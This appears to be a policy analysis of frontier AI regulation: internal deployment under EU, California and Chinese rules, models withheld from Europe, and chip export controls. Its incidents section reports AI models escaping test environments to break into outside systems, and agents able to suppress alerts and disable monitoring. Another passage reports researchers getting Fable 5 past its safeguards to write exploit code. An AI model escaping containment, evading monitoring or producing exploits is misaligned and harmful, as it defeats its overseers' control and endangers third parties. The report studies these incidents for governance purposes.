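The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They also promise to proceed with developing, using or releasing a model only if the risk is acceptable. The Code also names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But these duties apply to models that the Act covers, so they apply more clearly to a model intended for the European market than to one that will only be used inside the company.

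The AI Office also learns less about internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires a detailed model report only when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

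Neither statute defines "extensively". Ten engineers trying a model for a week probably doesn't count as extensive use, and a thousand agents writing most of the company's code probably does, but the developer decides the cases in between. It also decides which later changes to a model require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that the company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may look minor, yet by March the system could be much more capable than the one the company assessed. The state gets only a summary and has no independent means of checking it.

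China's Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research bodies that do not offer their generative AI to the public in mainland China. The exemption made sense for rules mainly about what the public reads, because the public does not see an internal model's output, but it applies no matter how capable the model is. The trial guideline on ethics committees comes closer to covering internal development, because its expert reviews could extend to a highly autonomous internal system.

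| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use alone trigger duties? | Disputed, and unlikely if all use is outside the EU | Yes, for large developers | Not under the Interim Measures |
| What must the developer assess? | Systemic risk throughout the model's life, if the Act covers it | Catastrophic risk from internal use | No specific test, though some high-risk work needs ethics review |
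| What does the regulator receive? | The safety framework and serious incident reports | Quarterly summaries and incident reports | No regular report on internal models |

### The 2026 incidents as a test of jurisdiction

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's models escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The developers had not released any product to the organisations whose systems their models entered, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered the danger.

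Both developers are based in San Francisco. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, an office in Paris and users around the world. None of the frontier rules depends mainly on where a server is located. New York's act may come closest once it takes effect, because an agent active inside a New York company's systems might count as operating in the state.

The EU's claim rests mainly on the developers' business in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, the companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

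Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident. It filed no formal report on a later one, known as RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it, so the missing report does not prove a breach.

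California has a simpler claim to jurisdiction because OpenAI is based there, but SB 53 fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. According to the law firm Freshfields, the incidents that must be reported under SB 53 include a loss of control that causes injury. A break-in that injures nobody is covered only if it meets another part of the definition, such as the clause on models that deceive their developer.

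California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit mainly alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

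The nuisance claim matters for internal deployment because it concerns conduct that endangers the public, whether or not OpenAI had released the model. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint covers both development and testing. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

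Attorney General Sunday of Pennsylvania joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI, in a statement that described the model as "released" in July. Bastians and Herbosch say the escape happened during an internal evaluation. The difference matters little for a demand for information, but it could decide a case under a law that applies only to released models.

These cases were relatively easy for California because the developers were local. If an unreleased agent at a Chinese lab had broken into Hugging Face, China's Interim Measures would not have applied, and the AI Office would have had a weak claim against a lab with no European business. American authorities could still have treated the break-in as a crime, but they would have had trouble getting evidence from the lab or changing how it tested its models.

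### Ordinary development or arbitrage

Keeping a model internal is usually an ordinary stage of development, because developers need time to test it and fix its faults. OpenAI held GPT-4 back before any of these frontier duties existed. A law that made this period too burdensome could push companies to release models sooner, with less testing.

Internal use before release becomes arbitrage if a developer prolongs it, or never releases the model, partly to avoid duties that release would trigger. Lost sales usually discourage this, but they matter less as models get better at AI research, because a company can use its strongest model to build the next one while selling a weaker one. The company keeps much of the benefit, and the public is still at risk if the model escapes or its weights are stolen. Kwon and Casper expect companies to arrange their work to preserve such advantages, but they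 do not document a developer that kept a model internal because of the law.

### What a rule would have to say

To close the gap, a rule would have to take effect before release and define when it starts to apply. Kwon and Casper offer two ways to define that point. A functional trigger would apply when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. This corresponds closely to the danger, but regulators would depend on the company to tell them when one of these conditions is met. A mechanical trigger, such as a cap on the total computation a model may use while working internally, is easier to verify but corresponds less closely to the danger.

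Duties triggered only by a cap on operations would start too late. If the cap were 10²³ operations and a model needed 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, it could write 2.5 × 10¹¹ tokens before the duties began. A thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second would take about 58 days to reach the cap, while the Hugging Face breach lasted days, according to the state coalition. The rule would therefore also need to apply as soon as a model gets tools that could let it affect outside systems, including during a test.

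The research exemption should depend on containment. A developer could test a model for dangerous abilities without meeting the full set of duties, as long as it kept the model isolated and had someone check the isolation first. If the model escaped, the developer would lose the exemption and have to report the escape, even if nobody was hurt.

Regulators would also need more than summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) groups the necessary information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Companies could publish some of it and report the rest confidentially, since details of their defences could help an attacker. Kwon and Casper also suggest giving regulators the underlying test data, and note that American nuclear inspectors already work on site with access to monitoring data.

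EU legislators could make the Act explicitly cover internal use, though the rule would still need a connection to the EU, such as the developer's business there. California could define "extensively" and require reports of serious escapes that injure nobody. China would have to end its exemption for highly capable internal models or write a separate rule for them.

Enforcement would remain difficult because a regulator has to learn that an internal model exists before asking about it. Kwon and Casper suggest blocking a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies. That would put pressure on a developer with products to sell, but not on one that keeps everything internal. In the latter case, the regulator's only source may be an employee willing to report a violation.

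## Models and features withheld from Europe

A developer can also sell a model to the public in most of the world but keep it out of Europe. American companies have done this repeatedly since 2024, and people on both sides of the argument over European regulation cite the results. The table lists the best-known cases, with delays measured from the American release unless otherwise noted.

| Date | Model or feature | Developer's stated reason | Law involved | Delay and outcome |
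|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, web app | Unclear | Unclear | 71 days; no delay for software developers |
| May 2024 | Google's AI Overviews in search | European regulation | Privacy, competition and AI law all suspected | About 10 months; several EU countries got it in March 2025 |
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Having to open its systems to rivals | Digital Markets Act (DMA) | About 5 months; arrived in spring 2025 |
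| July 2024 | Meta's multimodal Llama models | Unpredictable regulation | Mainly privacy (GDPR) | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU developers |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | No specific law | AI Act suspected | About 4 weeks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Danger of cyberattacks | None in the EU | Restricted almost everywhere; offered to the EU by June |
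| June 2026 | Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Having to open its systems to rivals | DMA | No launch date as of September |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order from the US government | American export controls | Fable 5 back after 19 days; an EU agency got Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| July 2026 | Google's Gemini Spark agent | None | Unclear | Still unavailable in September |

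### How common the delays are

The fullest count of delayed or withheld models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It compares release dates for 375 language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

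GovAI then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. It tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases to regulation and nine to other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The total of 68 seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41.

Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text products. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study and also names the GDPR as the primary cause.

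GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data could show little about the Act's effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until after that period ended.

Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, all the publicly released models in the study reached Europe without delay. Europeans have also rarely had to wait for the best model. The exception was Claude 3 Opus in 2024, but European companies could build products on it through its API from the first day. If the AI Act's duties had applied then, Anthropic could not have avoided them by delaying only the web app, because the model was already on the EU market through the API.

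### Privacy and competition law

Apple's two delays are the easiest to explain because Apple cited the DMA both times. The DMA requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second delay has no timetable. Apple complained that it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (ABC News, 2026). Both sides describe a dispute about competition.

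The affected devices fit this explanation. Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads, and the DMA's strictest duties apply to their operating systems but not to the Mac's. There would be no reason for a rule about catastrophic risk to distinguish phones from laptops.

Meta's case is more disputed. ActuIA, a French AI news site, attributes the company's decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models from Europe to the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act together. The GDPR is the most likely cause of the three. A month before the announcement, Meta had paused plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts because the Irish privacy regulator asked it to.

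The models' sizes are also evidence that the AI Act was not the main reason Meta withheld them. In July 2024, Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although its training had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. It then withheld Llama 3.2's image models, the largest of which built on a 70-billion-parameter text model. Training that text model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens), and adding vision probably left the total below the threshold. A company trying to avoid the Act's frontier duties would have withheld the 405B model and released the image models.

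The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the DMA, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's to the AI Act. But OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode reached the EU in October 2024, ten months before the Act's duties for frontier models began. If the Act did cause that delay, its limits on emotion-recognition software are a likelier reason than those duties, since the product responds to a speaker's tone of voice.

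Google has said the least about its reasons. When it held AI Overviews back from Europe, many European policymakers suspected American companies of slowing their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The companies said they were being prudent.

Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a customer's browser and saved passwords, reached more than 160 countries in July 2026 but not the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. Google gave no reason (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). Neither the AI Act nor the DMA is law in Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, so neither can explain all the exclusions. The DMA could still explain the European ones, because Google would soon have to let rival assistants on Android match Spark's abilities.

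### A model restricted almost everywhere

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a model withheld because of extreme danger. In April 2026, Anthropic limited it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations because it feared that wider access would make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that European authorities had almost no insight into the model while the UK was already testing it.

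Most Americans could not use Mythos either, so Anthropic did not single out Europe. By the end of May, Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. Dubois and Murgia (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* that the company had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, but the two sides still had to agree on conditions, including how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems. According to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, American officials had recently blocked wider distribution on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been free to decide alone.

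The case raised the question of whether a developer has any obligations in the EU for a model it does not sell there. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considers it unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that someone uses to hack European systems. CMS adds that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic's partners were using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own live systems, which looks like the real-world testing that the exemption excludes.

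The Commission takes a broader view of the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. Regnier said in April that signatories must assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. If he is right, a signatory cannot escape its commitments by withholding a model from the EU, though it could still leave the Code.

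IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier also said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. It adds that OpenAI had already given the Commission access to one of its own new models. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five weeks after the powers took effect, but Anthropic had made its offer in June, so the timing does not show that the powers led to the access. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency still had no access to the next version, Mythos 5.1.

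### The American export directive

In June 2026, Europeans lost access to two Anthropic models because of a US government order. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted security partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either one.

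The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added that its less capable models, and some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities,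 a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching.

The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about products that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. Mayer Brown considers the use of both unprecedented. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

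The directive is no longer in force. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, first for American organisations that the government had approved.

The restrictions treated European defenders unevenly. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, while ENISA went without access. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after the selected partners first did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). GovAI concludes that American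 security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code

In July 2025, Meta said it would not sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The company had still not signed in June 2026.

Meta refused to sign the Code but kept serving European customers and still had to comply with the Act. Its refusal made closer scrutiny more likely, since the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

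Meta could also have signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Elon Musk's xAI did, and left out transparency and copyright. It did not, which suggests that its objections went beyond copyright. But opposing one way of showing compliance is different from arranging the business so that the duty no longer applies.

### Whether any of this was arbitrage

An activity counts as regulatory arbitrage only if it escapes the stricter rule and continues with the same benefits and risks. Most of the delayed features do not escape the AI Act's frontier duties, because those duties apply to the model rather than to each feature built on it. Siri AI runs on technology from Google, which already sells its Gemini models in Europe, so keeping Siri AI off European iPhones does little to reduce anyone's frontier duties. The same is probably true of Gemini Spark.

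Meta's multimodal models come closest to the definition of arbitrage. The company lowered its legal exposure in Europe while people elsewhere went on using the models. Because it was offering the weights free of charge, the lost profit in the inequality for deciding when avoidance pays was close to zero. Meta's licence barred European developers but let Europeans use products that others had built with the models, and a criminal could ignore the licence. This is a fairly good case of arbitrage, but mainly against privacy law.

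Anthropic gave up customers for Mythos Preview almost everywhere to reduce the danger, which is close to what a frontier safety rule would require. It also remained subject to California's SB 53. The developer had no choice about the export directive, which it publicly opposed.

Withholding a dangerous model can leave Europe worse defended, even when it isn't arbitrage. Criminals elsewhere could still use a hacking model to attack European power companies, but the companies' security staff could not use it to find flaws in their systems first. ENISA was in roughly that position with Mythos 5 until September.

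### What would show that a developer avoided frontier duties

None of these cases shows a developer keeping a model out of Europe to avoid frontier safety duties. They do not rule it out either, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026 and a company has little reason to publicise such a motive.

Comparing countries would give good evidence. If a developer released a text model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the UK and Switzerland but not in the EU, privacy law would be a weaker explanation, since all three have broadly similar privacy rules. The case would be stronger if the DMA did not cover the developer and its smaller models still reached the EU on time.

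Documents would be even better evidence of motive. A launch plan that listed the cost of an AI Act assessment as a reason to skip Europe would settle the question. The AI Office may also have a lead in its own files. If a company notified it of a model with systemic risk and then never launched that model in the EU, the Office would have good reason to ask why.

It is too early for statistics to help much. The four developers in GovAI's study averaged about four releases a month over the whole study. Even at twice that pace, they would have released about 31 models between 2 August, when enforcement began, and early December 2026. At the old delay rate of 11%, three or four of those would reach the EU late, and one or two more delays could easily be chance.

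The study also covers the wrong companies for this purpose. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are large American developers that could lose a lot of business by staying out of Europe. A small lab with few European customers, or one that gives its weights away, has much more to gain from staying out, and its absence would attract less attention.

### Companies that stayed and an invitation to move

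Most of the large developers have stayed in Europe. CFG's *AI preparedness* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the signatories of the Code, which they could have refused to sign, as Meta did. Some are also expanding. Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened an office in Milan in May 2026, having already set up in London, Dublin, Zurich, Munich and Paris, and planned to triple its workforce outside the United States. The company gave rising demand as the reason. This expansion is evidence against the idea that the AI Act drives frontier developers out, though it does not rule out that the Act is expensive to comply with.

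The export directive led Austria's government to try to attract Anthropic to the EU. On 28 June 2026, Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported a letter from Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Pröll proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how it would work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. Mieves, a German politician who had made a similar proposal, told DW that it would probably fail but that Europe needed to think bigger.

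If Anthropic accepted, it would be moving to where frontier rules are stricter to escape a different kind of government power, and the move might not be enough. The June directive covered re-exports as well as exports, so transferring existing models from San Francisco to Vienna would have needed a licence while the order was in force. The Recursive, a technology news site, points out that a relocated lab would still depend on American chips and cloud companies. Washington could regain its influence by restricting either one.

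## Where the computing power is, and how far training can move

If Anthropic had accepted Austria's invitation, it would have needed a place to train its models as well as offices for its staff. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

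### How the chips are distributed

Epoch AI estimated those national shares in October 2026 from customs records and domestic production figures. Its *AI Chip Owners* separately counts the chips by company, using corporate disclosures and analysts' estimates. By that count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

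Two other measures give China a larger share. Epoch AI once counted known clusters of AI chips, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measured the power capacity of data centres.

| What researchers counted | United States | China | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Smuggled or misdeclared chips |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Owners often rent their chips to others |
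| Known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Clusters that nobody has disclosed |
| Data-centre power, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | Includes data centres without AI chips |

Measured by electrical power, China has about 22% of the world total, more than four times its share of chip ownership. Ordinary web servers account for some of that difference. The rest suggests that China is short of advanced chips rather than places to run them.

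The Chinese figures are also the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds an unknown amount. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Trade records are consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

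None of these counts shows who uses a chip. OpenAI, for example, gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and a Chinese company can train a model on chips that a British company owns in Norway.

### What a frontier run needs

A frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips working on one model, and enough electricity to run them for weeks or months. The chips also need fast links to one another. In a common arrangement, groups of chips process different parts of the training data, calculate changes to the model's parameters, and combine their results before the next step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 800 gigabytes. Sending it between two cities over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds, which is a long wait if each step takes only a few seconds. Links inside a data centre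 are much faster, so developers prefer to keep the chips together.

Staffing is the easiest part of moving training, because engineers can run it from another continent and only maintenance technicians have to be on site. A developer can therefore move its computing without moving its offices or most of its legal ties.

The best published price for an offshore site is about $69,000 per chip, based on ByteDance's $2.5 billion project to deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The largest American sites have hundreds of thousands of chips of the same generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. The estimates below assume that each chip sustains 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second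 and needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| | 36,000 chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at ByteDance's price | $2.5 billion | $21 billion |
| Power | 72 megawatts | 600 megawatts |
| Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | 36 days | 4 days |

Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders can complete 100 megawatts in 12 months. Even at that pace, the smaller site would take most of a year. Crews can build several halls of a larger site at once, but a 600-megawatt power supply is harder to find. The cost estimate may also be too low, since ByteDance's price may not cover the building or its grid connection.

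The chips would cost much the same in the Gulf states, where capital and energy are plentiful. But a developer would need an American licence to send them to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, and getting one could add months. Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

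The cost of complying with frontier safety rules is tiny compared with these sums. The hypothetical American lab that paid €100 million a year to comply with the AI Act would have to avoid that cost for about two centuries to pay for the larger site. A developer that has to build a new site anyway would lose much less by choosing another country, so rules are more likely to affect where developers build their next data centre than to make them move an existing one.

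### Which rules a move would escape

Developers that moved their chips to another jurisdiction would still face nearly all the frontier duties. The EU's duties apply to models placed on its market, China's service rules apply to services offered to the public in China, and New York's law will cover models trained elsewhere if their developers offer them in the state.

The reach of California's SB 53 is less clear, because the law has no territorial clause and doesn't mention where training happens. A developer's connection to the state therefore depends on its headquarters, staff or customers. California's courts have authority over a company based there, and a company based elsewhere could probably be sued there over a model it sells to Californians.

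Developers already routinely train models outside California. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. If SB 53 applied only to models trained on chips in California, it would miss much of the industry that legislators meant to cover.

A developer could still argue that California has no authority to regulate work done in Texas. The US Supreme Court weakened this kind of argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The precedent fits a model sold in California better than one that a Texan company uses only internally. To escape SB 53 with any confidence, a developer would have to move the company out of California and give up its customers there, whether or not it also moved the data centre.

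Some rules do depend on where a data centre is built. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, to clarify its terms for power plants built beside data centres, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Weighs in on PJM Data Center Co-Location Rules* (2025). A developer that builds in Texas, which has its own grid, avoids those terms. Developers could avoid a licensing requirement for large data centres in the same way if it applied only to sites on the licensing government's territory, though none of the European, American or Chinese frontier safety rules includes such a requirement.

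Data rules can also discourage Chinese companies from moving training abroad. Fudzilla reports that they may not take private data out of China, which limits what they can train on elsewhere.

### How Chinese labs trained abroad

Export controls are the location-based rules that matter most for frontier training, and Chinese labs have avoided them on a large scale by renting computing capacity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary abroad. Guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed this in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them out, because BIS advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 left rented computing capacity outside export controls, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing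 Capabilities* (2026) explains.

The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest Chinese developers, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported the same practice, according to Tom's Hardware (*Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*). Chinese companies could also have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

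The practice reached Europe too. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance used a Norwegian data centre owned by the British company Nscale through a Singaporean subsidiary. That subsidiary supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's deals with Chinese customers are now worth about $3 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One of these deals gives Tencent the use of 6,000 newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

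It is hard to estimate how much American computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips reserved for American frontier labs, and adjusting for buyers whose business was unclear, leaves about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory rent. The deals reported by journalists add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably closer to this number. Analysts at ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million, which would increase the computing power available to China by at least 80%.

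Chinese demand also mattered to the host countries. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says Chinese firms dominate the Southeast Asian rental market. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes only 30% of demand from large cloud companies to Chinese firms, but it covers a wider region, including Japan, and counts facilities that companies build for themselves.

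This is the best-documented case of regulatory arbitrage in frontier AI. The stricter rule covered buying chips but not renting them, and the labs went on training with rented ones. Their motive is unusually easy to infer, because they were renting the same chips they could not buy. Tom's Hardware notes that renters may face queues, delays over long distances and less freedom to customise the machines than owners have.

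The line between arbitrage and non-compliance is harder to draw for Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company in July 2026 of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Renting the servers was generally legal, but acquiring them without a licence would have broken the rules. Two weeks later, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad.

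Whatever Moonshot did, the rule at issue was a trade control, and training in Thailand did not exempt the lab from any duty to test its model or publish a safety framework. The case shows that AI developers will rearrange their computing when a rule threatens their supply of chips, but it is weak evidence that they would do so to avoid safety duties, which burden them far less.

### The licence rule of 19 November 2026

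BIS closed most of the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for use in a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers Macau. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also applies when someone later turns an existing site over to Chinese customers. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

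"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 scores about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the limit. At the rate assumed above, they would need more than a year to perform even 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Garcia Herrero is right that the limit covers almost any AI data centre.

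A lab might try to rent 300 chips at each of many sites, but it would need 120 sites to match ByteDance's project in Malaysia. The rule also adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, though it is debatable whether that includes sites that exchange results only every few hours. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. This is sensible compliance advice, but it could also help an operator stay under the limit.

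The exemption for recommendation systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, may be easier to exploit. ByteDance needs such systems, and a regulator would struggle to tell from outside whether the same chips were also training a language model.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. BIS has also made claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If a court accepted those claims, some rentals that looked like arbitrage would have been violations.

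Companies reacted within days. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported on 6 November that Moonshot had been looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe. But a rule that covers data centres everywhere makes Europe no safer than Asia. The company then dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that Nvidia has temporarily stopped shipments to partners in Southeast Asia.

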